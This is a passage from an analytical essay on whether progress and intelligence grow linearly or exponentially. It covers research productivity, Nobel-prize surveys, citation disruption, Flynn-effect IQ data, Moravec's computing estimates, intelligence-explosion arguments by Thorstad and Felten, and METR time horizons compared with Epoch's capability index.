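Research productivity also fell in most other cases. According to MIT Sloan, the productivity of drug research, measured by approvals in the United States, fell by 3.5% a year, a rate that would halve it in about 20 years. A firm now needs about 15 times as many researchers as it did 30 years ago for the same growth. In cancer research, productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined, so ideas may get easier to find for a while when a field is young. According to the blog Nintil, these results measure what steady progress requires. The blog also mentions a 2020 follow-up that extends the method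 beyond the United States.

The cases shouldn't be averaged together, though. The writer Alexey Guzey objects that Bloom and colleagues define an idea differently across cases. Output is the percentage gain in density for chips but the number of years of life saved for cancer, so doubling the years saved each year would count as a doubling of output rather than as steady growth. Each case can still show that its own kind of progress now takes more research, but an 18-fold fall in research productivity in one case can't be compared directly with a 1.2-fold fall in another.

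### Asking scientists which discovery mattered more

In a 2018 article for The Atlantic, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to measure results more directly. They gave physicists, chemists and life scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own fields and asked which was more important. The economist Matt Clancy gives a typical pair in *Science is getting harder*: giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize) and the Compton effect (1927 prize). Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often a discovery from each decade beat one from another decade.

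In a survey comparing scientific discoveries, physicists favored those made from the 1910s through the 1930s. Discoveries in chemistry and medicine were rated slightly better over the course of the century, but the improvement was much smaller than the growth in the number of scientists. Chollet cites the survey as evidence that the importance of the discoveries made in a given period has stayed flat in every field.

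The survey can't quite show that, because the Nobel committees award one prize a year in each field. If every prize-winning discovery is equally important, their total importance rises linearly, whether science makes ten great discoveries a year or a thousand. A large increase in good discoveries should raise the standard of the winners, since the committees would have more to choose from, but by much less than the increase in discoveries. Older discoveries also had more time to prove useful and get into textbooks. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the best discoveries haven't become much more important, but weak evidence about how many there are.

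The results end with the 1980s. Collison and Nielsen, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), write that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by then. Clancy reports that the share of awards going to work published in the previous twenty years fell from about 90% before the 1970s to close to 50% by 2015. UnHerd suggests that either the committees have become more cautious or there are fewer obvious breakthroughs.

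A backlog of prize-worthy discoveries would also lengthen the wait between a discovery and its prize. Suppose scientists make two such discoveries a year, and the committee honours one a year, in the order they were made. After forty years it has reached the fortieth discovery, which is twenty years old, and the delay keeps growing. A longer wait could therefore mean that scientists are making great discoveries faster than the committee can honour them, rather than that science is slowing down.

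### Titles, innovations and citations

Staša Milojević's *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science and how it has changed* compares the number of papers with the range of subjects they cover. It measures that range by counting how many different phrases, such as "scanning tunnelling microscopy", appear among 10,000 phrases from the titles of about 3,000 papers published in the same period. From 1900 to 2020 the number of papers grew roughly exponentially, doubling every nine years after the Second World War and every 15 years since the mid-1970s. The number of different phrases grew only linearly, and from 2004 it grew more slowly or not at all.

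At first sight this is the measurement Chollet needed. But no sample can contain more than 10,000 different phrases, which bends the curve. If all concepts are equally common, the expected counts are:

| Concepts in all of science | Different phrases in the sample |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,323 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 |
| 20,000 | 7,869 |
| 40,000 | 8,848 |

The left column doubles at every step, but the gains in the right column shrink. Exponential growth in concepts could therefore look linear or even stagnant on this measure. These numbers are only an illustration, because real concepts are not equally common. The ceiling can't explain a fall, such as the one Milojević found in medicine, which has covered a narrower range since around 2009 while physics, astronomy and biology kept expanding. Small teams also covered a wider range than large ones.

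Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, took a list of more than 7,000 innovations from a reference history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. In a 2005 paper he reported that the rate had peaked in 1873, and he estimated that it had since fallen to about seven innovations per billion people per year, the same as in 1600. The world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per person means about twelve times as many innovations a year. The decline he found is only in the rate per person, and most people don't do research. The compilers of such a list may also miss recent innovations whose importance is not yet obvious.

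Citations are another way to separate important papers from routine ones. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents were becoming less disruptive, based on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They measured disruption with an index from −1 to 1, which is the average score of later papers. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the original but none of the original's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. A high average suggests that the original made earlier work unnecessary.

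The average disruptiveness of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew enormously. Taken at face value, this is very close to Chollet's picture, in which exponentially growing effort produces a constant flow of important results.

A team led by Vincent Holst challenged the data in 2024. If a database has no record of a paper's references, it can't show that later papers cite them, so any later paper that cites the original scores +1. Such gaps are more common among older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. Holst's team argued that papers with missing references produced most of the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when they leave those papers out, even in their critics' dataset.

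Longer reference lists create another bias. Suppose a later paper that cites the original has a 2% chance of also citing each of the original's references. If the original has ten references, the chance that the later paper cites at least one is 18%, and the expected index is 0.63. With forty references, the chance rises to 55% and the expected index falls to −0.11, although the science is no less original. Some decline in disruptiveness is still plausible, but its size is very uncertain. The index is also a poor measure of importance. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham that transformed computational chemistry scores −0.22, because people kept citing the work it built on.

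### Linear and exponential readings of the same record

Chollet and Yudkowsky can disagree about the shape of the growth curve for the same history because the shape depends on the unit, as it does with chess ratings. For example, chip density grows exponentially when measured in transistors but linearly when measured in doublings.

Whether research productivity has declined also depends on the unit. Bloom and colleagues divide the percentage gain by the number of researchers, and on that measure productivity falls to one-eighteenth of its initial level. If they counted added transistor density instead, each researcher would add about 58,000 times as much per year at the end of the period as at the start. The data are compatible with either measure, but economists have good reasons to prefer percentages, since growth in living standards is normally expressed that way too.

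Progress in physics is harder to measure than progress in chips, because physics has no unit to count like the transistor. Collison and Nielsen's survey only ranks discoveries, so it can't show whether their total importance has grown linearly or exponentially. Chollet calls scientific progress "measurably linear", but nobody can measure understanding that precisely. GDP doesn't measure it either, so it can't show that understanding has grown exponentially.

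The research effort needed for the next step is easier to compare, at least where people agree on what the step is. In the chip example, each doubling of density took about 16% more researchers than the one before, whether one calls the doublings linear or exponential. If that pattern continued and the number of researchers stopped growing, each doubling would take about 16% longer than the last. If research effort grew by more than 7.5% a year, through hiring or through AI systems that do the work, each doubling would take less than two years.

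## A century of intelligence test scores

Psychologists have given the same intelligence test questions to people born decades apart. Comparing their scores comes closer to showing whether individual people have become better at thinking, which counts of papers and patents can't show. The first widely used tests date from 1905, so this record covers only about four generations.

### How a raw score becomes an IQ

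A test taker gets a raw score, such as the number of right answers. To convert raw scores into IQs, the publisher gives the test to a large sample meant to represent the population, sets the sample's average at 100, and counts each standard deviation as 15 points. If the sample averages 30 right answers out of 60, with a standard deviation of 6, someone with 36 right answers has an IQ of 115, and someone with 42 has an IQ of 130, which about 2% of the sample reach.

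If a new sample takes the same test thirty years later and averages 33.6 right answers, its average IQ on the old norms is 109. Publishers periodically issue a new version and reset the average to 100, so published scores don't show the rise. James Flynn of the University of Otago found it by comparing the scores of people who had taken both an old version and a new one. They scored higher on the old one because its norms came from an earlier, lower-scoring sample. In 1984 he reported that the American average had risen by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or three points per decade. Psychologists had noticed rising scores before but mostly blamed sampling errors. The rise is now called the Flynn effect.

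Researchers can also give one unchanged test to successive generations. Both methods have weaknesses, since new versions often change the questions as well as the norms, and later samples may include different kinds of people. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, used both methods on the same 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who were tested from 1957 to 1999 at ages 7 to 15. On a given version, children born a decade later scored about three points higher, and scores dropped whenever a new version was introduced. The rise is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of either method.

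### Gains since 1909

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. The gains differed by the kind of ability:

| Ability | Typical task | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | continue a number series | 4.1 |
| Spatial | rotate an object mentally | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | several subtests combined | 2.8 |
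| Crystallised | define a word or name a capital city | 2.1 |

The full-scale gain adds up to about 29 points, or two standard deviations. Over long stretches it can look like a straight line. Flynn, in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, a lecture, gives American children's gains between successive versions of one test as 0.31, 0.32 and 0.36 points a year from 1947 to 2002. But Pietschnig and Voracek found that lines with several bends fit the worldwide data significantly better than a single straight line. These are their full-scale figures:

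| Period | Points per decade |
|---|---|
| Early twentieth century | 0.8 |
| 1920s to 1935 | 7.2 |
| 1935 to 1947 | 2.1 |
| 1947 to 1976 | 3.0 |
| Since 1976 | 2.3 |

Growth in test scores sped up sharply once, between the world wars, and never returned to that pace. Crystallised scores rose by only 0.4 points per decade after 1987. Gains sped up for a while in some countries. For example, Flynn reports that Dutch gains got larger every decade from 1952 to 1982.

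### Where scores stopped rising

Norway has some of the best evidence of a reversal, because its armed forces tested nearly all young men. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 to test the theory that the average was falling because less able parents had more children. If that were the cause, scores would fall across the population but not from older to younger brothers, since younger brothers don't inherit worse genes on average.

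Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains the comparison. The scores of first-born sons rose until the 1975 birth cohort and then fell. Brothers showed the same turn after an allowance for birth order, but their decline was much smaller. The two trends matched fully only after further adjustments, including one for men with missing scores, who tended to have low-scoring brothers. The exact match therefore depends on the adjustments, but even the simpler comparison shows a rise and a fall within families, which genes can't explain. (The studies of ancient DNA concern changes over thousands of years, not a few decades.)

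An ageing test could produce the same pattern, because younger brothers also take it later. Norway has used the same questions since 1954. If a word on the test has gone out of use, a young man today may miss it even if his vocabulary is as large as his father's was. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) checked whether the test still measures the same thing. It found that the decline came mainly from the word and number tests and did not reflect a fall in general ability. It advises against comparing the scores over time without allowing for such changes.

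*Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) examined the scores of 394,378 U.S. adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Overall scores fell, as did scores for matrix reasoning (completing visual patterns) and for letter and number series. The trend in verbal reasoning didn't reach the study's threshold of 0.02 standard deviations (0.3 IQ points) a year, the usual rate of the Flynn effect. Scores for rotating objects mentally rose between 2011 and 2018.

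The participants were volunteers on a site that advertised a personality test. Northwestern University's *Americans’ IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023) quotes Dworak's warning that people may have got worse at taking such tests. They may also have put less effort into the questions unrelated to personality. The result is decent evidence that the old gains no longer show up everywhere, but weak evidence that Americans are becoming less able.

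Some declines are hard to attribute to outdated questions or unmotivated volunteers. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population* (Oberleiter, Patzl and Fries, 2024) reports that fluid intelligence scores fell in representative samples of German students between 2012 and 2022, on a test that worked the same way throughout. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a data synthesis that found declines in 13 countries.

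Test scores are still rising among older Europeans. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* summarises a 2026 study of more than 128,000 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries, tested between 2005 and 2022. Verbal fluency, measured by how many animals a person can name in a minute, rose by about four IQ points per decade. Immediate recall of a word list rose by 3.2 points and basic numeracy by less than one. The gains shrank considerably when the researchers adjusted for age and education. They are compatible with the declines elsewhere, because everyone in the study was born by 1972, before the Norwegian turning point. Older people may be showing gains that their generation made in youth.

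### What a gain of 30 points means

Suppose a test from 1909 is still used a century later, and the average person now scores 130 on the original norms. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person today does as well on the test as someone near the top 2% did in 1909. That is a large change, but it doesn't mean people are 30% more intelligent.

An IQ gives a person's position relative to the standardisation sample, on a scale with no true zero, so the size of a percentage gain depends on which numbers the publisher chose:

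| Scale | Old average | New average | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ (average 100, standard deviation 15) | 100 | 130 | 30% |
| Average 500, standard deviation 100 | 500 | 700 | 40% |
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 2 | undefined |

All three rows describe the same people giving the same answers, but the first implies a doubling time of 264 years, the second implies 206 years, and the third has no doubling time. "Exponential growth in IQ" therefore has no clear meaning.

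Raw scores have a true zero, but their percentage increase still depends on which questions the test includes. In the 60-question example, a gain of two standard deviations takes the average from 30 right answers to 42, an increase of 40%. If the publisher added ten questions so easy that everyone got them right, the same gain would take the average from 40 to 52, an increase of 30%. A raw score also has a maximum, so an average of 30 out of 60 could double only once.

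Exponential growth is hard to find in the scores, even if IQ points are treated as a quantity. An average score that started at 100 and grew 0.3% a year would gain 3.0 points in the first decade and 4.0 in the tenth. The recorded gains have instead shrunk since the 1970s.

Extending the trend backwards also leads to absurd results. Flynn notes that the average person in 1900 would have scored between 50 and 70 on recent norms, which would class most people of the time as intellectually disabled. In Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*, the psychologist David Hambrick points out that, if those scores were taken at face value, the average Briton of 1900 would have been unable to follow the rules of cricket. So a score of 70 on modern norms can't mean the same thing for someone in 1900 as for someone today.

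A rising average also leaves open whether the ablest people improved. If the whole bell curve moved up by 30 points, the share of people above 130 on the old norms would rise from 2.3% to 50%, or 22-fold. The share above 145 would rise from 0.13% to 16%, or almost 120-fold. That could matter a great deal if Florent Crivello is right that the fastest minds set the pace of progress. But the average would also rise if only low scorers improved. Scientific American cites an analysis of 1.7 million test results from American schoolchildren, in which the top 5% gained as fast as everyone else. Dworak and colleagues cite an earlier Danish study in which low scorers made most of the gains.

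### Sprinters and high jumpers

People who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this overlap with a single statistical factor, g, and usually interpret it as general cognitive ability. If g had risen, the subtests most closely tied to it should have risen most. Flynn's figures for American children between 1947 and 2002 don't follow that pattern:

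| Subtest | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Similarities (how are dawn and dusk alike?) | 24 |
| Coding | 18 |
| Block design | 16 |
| Comprehension | 11 |
| Vocabulary | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 2 |
| General information | 2 |

Similarities, vocabulary, arithmetic and information are all strongly tied to g, yet the first gained far more than the other three.

Flynn compares the subtests to the events of a decathlon. At any one time, good sprinters also tend to be good hurdlers and high jumpers, so a statistician would find a general athletic factor. If young people became obsessed with the 100 metres, sprinting might improve by a full standard deviation over thirty years, hurdling by half of one, and high jumping not at all, because too much speed at the bar makes it harder to turn forward motion into height. The best athletes would still be above average in every event, so the general factor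 would remain. That factor describes how people differ at one time, so the events don't have to improve together.

In Flynn's view, people in 1900 reasoned about concrete things but were not dull, and the spread of science taught later generations to use abstract categories and hypothetical cases. Scientific American retells his favourite example, from interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with Russian peasants in the 1920s. Luria told them that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that the North Pole always has snow. When he asked what colour the bears there were, they said they had only ever seen brown bears.

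The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued from the uneven gains that higher scores did not reflect a rise in general intelligence (g) and were probably an artefact, for instance of growing familiarity with tests. Pietschnig and Voracek also found smaller gains on tests more closely tied to g, although they sorted tests into only three broad groups.

Giangrande and colleagues found that eight of the 11 subtests rose by more or less than their links to general ability (g) predicted. A model in which only g rose still captured the overall gain reasonably well, and most departures from it were small to moderate. The statistical model fitted the data poorly by some standard measures, so the exact departures are uncertain. The researchers argue that such gains aren't hollow, since iodine deficiency and brain injuries also don't damage abilities in proportion to g, and nobody calls the harm unreal.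 This is a good reason not to dismiss the gains entirely, but it supports a claim about particular abilities and doesn't show how much g rose.

One explanation for the uneven pattern is that people increasingly specialise, which weakens the correlations between their abilities. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) reports weaker correlations and treats them as a cause of recent declines in scores. But *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found gains on most subtests and no meaningful change in the correlations among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested from 1992 to 2016. Specialisation may therefore explain some declines, but it doesn't seem to apply to every group.

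### Schooling, health and practice

Longer schooling almost certainly accounts for part of the rise. In Pietschnig and Voracek's data, adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests, as we would expect if people were staying in education longer. But schools mainly teach the kind of knowledge that crystallised tests measure, and scores on those tests rose least. Other researchers have found gains in infants, who were too young for school to have affected them.

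Better health could more easily explain the gains among infants. Nutrition improved and infectious disease declined over the same period. The slower gains of the 1940s may reflect wartime hunger and stress, although Pietschnig and Voracek didn't test this. Health could also explain the recent slowdown. Once nearly all children are well fed, more food brings little benefit, so scores would level off in an S-shaped curve.

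Familiarity with tests explains less. Flynn accepts that it contributed somewhat before 1947, when many people were taking a standardised test for the first time. But practice raises scores by a few points and then helps much less, while American gains continued at about the same pace for decades. People have also become more willing to guess on multiple-choice questions. Pietschnig and Voracek accept that guessing contributed, but point out that scores were rising before multiple-choice tests were common, and that guessing helps little on most of the knowledge tests.

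They favour an explanation that combines education, nutrition, disease and family size. This is plausible, though an explanation with so many parts is hard to refute. Their own data count against the claim that smaller families helped, because fluid and full-scale scores rose faster where birth rates were higher.

### The Flynn effect as part of an intelligence explosion

Rising scores seem to answer one objection to Tim Tyler's argument, that individual people are not getting cleverer. Flynn also described a feedback loop like Tyler's. He compared minds and culture to cars and roads, since better roads led engineers to build faster cars, which then needed better roads. Scientific American inferred from this loop that the rise in scores was unlikely to end this century, and that people in 2100 could score nearly 30 points higher than their ancestors. Declines in scores since then make this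 a poor forecast.

Tyler relies on the Flynn effect less than one might expect. In an online exchange about his claim that the intelligence explosion has already begun, he accepted that the effect will not go on forever. He said that by "effective intelligence" he mostly meant people together with their computers, and that machines would eventually contribute most of the growth.

The test record supports part of his case. It shows that a changed environment can greatly improve performance on some kinds of reasoning within two or three generations, without genetic change. It doesn't show exponential growth, and the feedback Flynn described was compatible with steady gains followed by a decline.

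IQ is also a poor measure of the combined system Tyler has in mind, because the tests measure what people can do without machines. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites researchers who attribute part of the decline in Norway's scores to people relying on digital tools for calculation. If they are right, Norwegians may have become better at arithmetic with a calculator while their test scores fell.

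## Computing power and the abilities of AI systems

Tim Tyler expects machines to contribute most of the future growth in intelligence. Growth in computing power is far better documented than growth in brains or stone tools, because engineers can count transistors and instructions exactly, and both counts have a true zero. But anyone who presents computers as the next stage of an old trend has to estimate how much computing power is equivalent to a brain and show that more computing power brings more ability.

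### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started from the retina, because researchers understood it well and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

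or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the brain at 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the retina and that volume is the right way to scale up. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have multiplied the retina's computing power by only 1,000 and given 1 million MIPS. He also assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he accepted probably isn't enough to simulate a real one. Moravec (2000) later called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Computing power for a given price was doubling every year when he wrote, and at that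 rate a hundredfold error would shift a forecast by less than seven years.

Moravec checked his estimate that the brain has about 100 million MIPS of computing power in two ways. The first uses memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, and computers have usually had about one megabyte per MIPS. This matches his estimate, but he assumed the one byte per synapse. The second check, in *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), uses chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov with about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess.

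Better software has since undermined the chess check. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite a study that found a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994. Moravec puts personal computers of that time at 10 to 30 MIPS, so Kasparov's level of chess needed at least 100,000 times less computing power than Deep Blue used. If the computing power needed for one skill can fall that far, a single MIPS figure for the whole brain doesn't mean much unless the program is also specified.

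### Ten million times faster than evolution

Moravec also compared how fast brains and computers grew. He matched the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems to the number of bits of memory in large computers:

| Neurons or bits | Animals | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | worm-like animals, 570 million years ago | 1940 |
| 100,000 | first vertebrates, 470 million | 1955 |
| A few million | amphibians, 370 million | 1965 |
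| Hundreds of millions | small mammals, 220 million | 1985 |
| Several billion | early primates, after 65 million | 1995 |
| About 20 billion | apes, 30 million | 2000 |
| 100 billion | humans | expected by 2005 |

Computers gained about as much in each decade as nervous systems had in each hundred million years, so they improved ten million times faster. The whole table covers about 28 doublings, which took computers 65 years, or 2.3 years each, and nervous systems 570 million years, or 20 million years each. The doubling time for nervous systems is a little longer than the 15 million years he gives for their mass.

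Moravec says the pairing of neurons with bits is arbitrary. Pairing each neuron with a thousand bits would make every computer date later without changing the ratio of the two rates. So the figure of ten million doesn't depend on the retina estimate, but it also implies nothing about intelligence, because it compares two amounts of hardware.

The animal column is also flawed, because small mammals didn't have the largest nervous systems of their day. Moravec mentions that the dinosaurs living around them had brains with several billion neurons, about as many as the early primates that arose after the dinosaurs died out. The largest nervous systems therefore hardly grew for well over a hundred million years. The climb looks steady only if we follow our own ancestors, which was Charles Lineweaver's objection to Jerison's chart.

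According to Moravec, a typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, which he compares to the brainpower of an insect. Computing became cheaper over this period, but AI researchers also spent less on it. Their machines cost about $10 million in the mid-1960s and $10,000 in the late 1980s, so the falling budgets cancelled out the falling prices. Power then rose to 1,000 MIPS by 2000, and in the same decade robots began to drive across whole countries and computers began to recognise speech. Moravec takes this as evidence that AI systems become more capable as computing power grows. The evidence is suggestive, but programs also improved during that decade, which could explain some of the progress.

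### Tenfold computing and small gains

Thompson and colleagues measured the relationship more carefully, by collecting records of performance and computing power in five fields:

| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Protein folding | match to the real molecule, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
| Weather | accuracy of the three-day forecast | a third of a degree |
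| Oil exploration (BP) | share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points |

In each field, performance rose by a roughly fixed amount each time computing power rose tenfold, so exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains. Differences in computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the differences in performance.

The structure of chess helps explain this. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Each extra move requires ten times as much computing, so the number of moves a program can look ahead grows with the logarithm of its speed. Chess programs used 38% more computing each year and gained 37.6 Elo points a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, the extra computing accounts for about 34 of those points. This probably overstates the effect of hardware, because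 algorithms improved over the same decades and a regression can't easily separate the effects of two things that rise together. Still, the Deep Blue team had similarly estimated a gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses these results to argue against forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. Thorstad asks anyone who accepts it to explain what sort of intelligence has grown so much, and why more of it should make a machine proportionally better at designing machines.

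If intelligence instead grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence requires hardware to grow faster than exponentially. For example, if intelligence is the logarithm of computing power, doubling intelligence means squaring computing power. Repeated doublings would take computing power from a thousand units to a million, then to a trillion, then to 10²⁴, a pace nobody could sustain for long.

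Thorstad anticipates the reply that these are the wrong measures of intelligence. He invites his opponents to name others that show consistent exponential growth, and writes that they have not yet produced any plausible ones.

### Felten's equation

The computer scientist Edward Felten made a similar argument in a blog post for Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre. He observed that chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. He then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. A machine's intelligence I would improve in proportion to its skill at design, and that skill would grow only with the logarithm of I:

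dI/dt = k log I

Over a long time T, the solution grows like T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The machine keeps improving itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With natural logarithms and k = 1 per year, going from 10 to 20 takes 3.7 years, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes 137 years.

Felten says he can't be sure that machine design resembles chess, but he finds it very plausible from his knowledge of computational complexity, the study of how much closer to a goal extra computing can get you. His equation shows that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, contrary to Good's claim that it "unquestionably" would, but it doesn't show which equation is right.

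The argument also depends on treating Elo as the natural measure of chess skill. As Toby Ord noted, Elo is a logarithmic scale. Ten times the computing adds 242 points, which multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by four. Measured by those odds, chess programs improved exponentially, by about 24% a year. At least three of the five measures also have limits that rule out sustained exponential growth. A protein model can't score above 100, a forecast can't have an error below zero, and BP's share of successful wells can't exceed 100%. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing, that share would go from zero to 100% with about 200 times the computing.

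Chess skill does grow exponentially when the unit is changed, but an intelligence explosion still doesn't follow. If design skill rises fourfold when intelligence rises tenfold, it is proportional to I^0.6, and Felten's equation becomes dI/dt = kI^0.6. Its solution grows roughly as T^2.5, which is much faster than T log T but still slower than any exponential. For exponential growth, a machine ten times as intelligent would have to improve itself ten times as fast, and for an explosion, more than ten times as fast. Chess records can't show whether machine design meets either condition.

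Odds aren't obviously the right measure of skill, either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the best chess programs would never lose to a person, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. The programs win largely because they never make a clear mistake.

### The same models in hours and in index points

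METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since published a measure of the kind Thorstad asked for. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI system on every task six times, fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the system spends on them.

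METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon is measured in hours, which have a true zero, so these doubling times are meaningful. Growth is at least exponential, since the doubling time has shortened.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, makes the same years look much calmer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, using a method from educational testing:

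expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together. The fit doesn't determine where zero is or how large a point is, so Epoch set both by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. On the original scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put progress at about 0.6 units a year.

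The table puts six models on both scales. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the others come from METR's January figures. (METR corrected an error in its calculations in March, so the January values are slightly out of date.)

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
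| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 4.1 | 141.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 5.1 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 5.9 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 6.5 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 7.7 | 155.0 |

The horizon rose about 200-fold in three years, while the index rose by 29 points. Each model's gain on the index since GPT-4 was between 3.7 and 4.1 points per doubling of the horizon. On this evidence, the index is close to a logarithm of the horizon.

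This is unsurprising given how METR and Epoch build their scales. METR's curve has the same form as Epoch's equation, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty of a task, so the logarithm of the horizon plays the same role as C. The index is linear only in the sense that Elo is, in that a given gain in points multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by a fixed factor. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles for which α is 0.21, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by 19. On WeirdML, a benchmark with an α of 0.08, the same gain multiplies them by three.

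The Effective Altruism Forum essay says the graphs of these measures are essentially the same graph with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 raised the horizon from about five hours to twelve, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, that step would be bigger than all earlier progress combined. On Epoch's index, the same step was one sixth of the gain since GPT-4. The intervals on the index have no deeper justification, though, because they depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the scores equally well.

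The horizon therefore meets Thorstad's challenge only in part. It is a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and it is relevant to predicting when AI systems could do work that takes a person a week. But nobody has shown that a two-hour task takes twice as much intelligence as a one-hour task, so the horizon's doubling time can't be taken as the doubling time of intelligence.

### Changes of pace that don't depend on the scale

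Converting the index to another smooth scale can bend its curve, but it can't create or remove a sudden change of speed, or alter the factor by which the speed changes. Suppose the index rises by 8 points a year and then abruptly by 15. Anything proportional to 2^(index/4) also starts to grow 15/8 times as fast at that moment.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that growth in capability scores sped up abruptly in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon in October 2024. If the two measures tracked the same quantity in different units, the accelerations should match, so the difference must come from the tasks or from noise. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work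 through a problem in writing before they answer.

The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the forum essay, benchmark designers choose questions that separate the current models, which could distort both measures in the same way. Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

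The choice of tasks also affects METR's trend. When METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with a new one of 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its two estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 for the same models fell from 165 days to 131.

### Beyond sixteen hours

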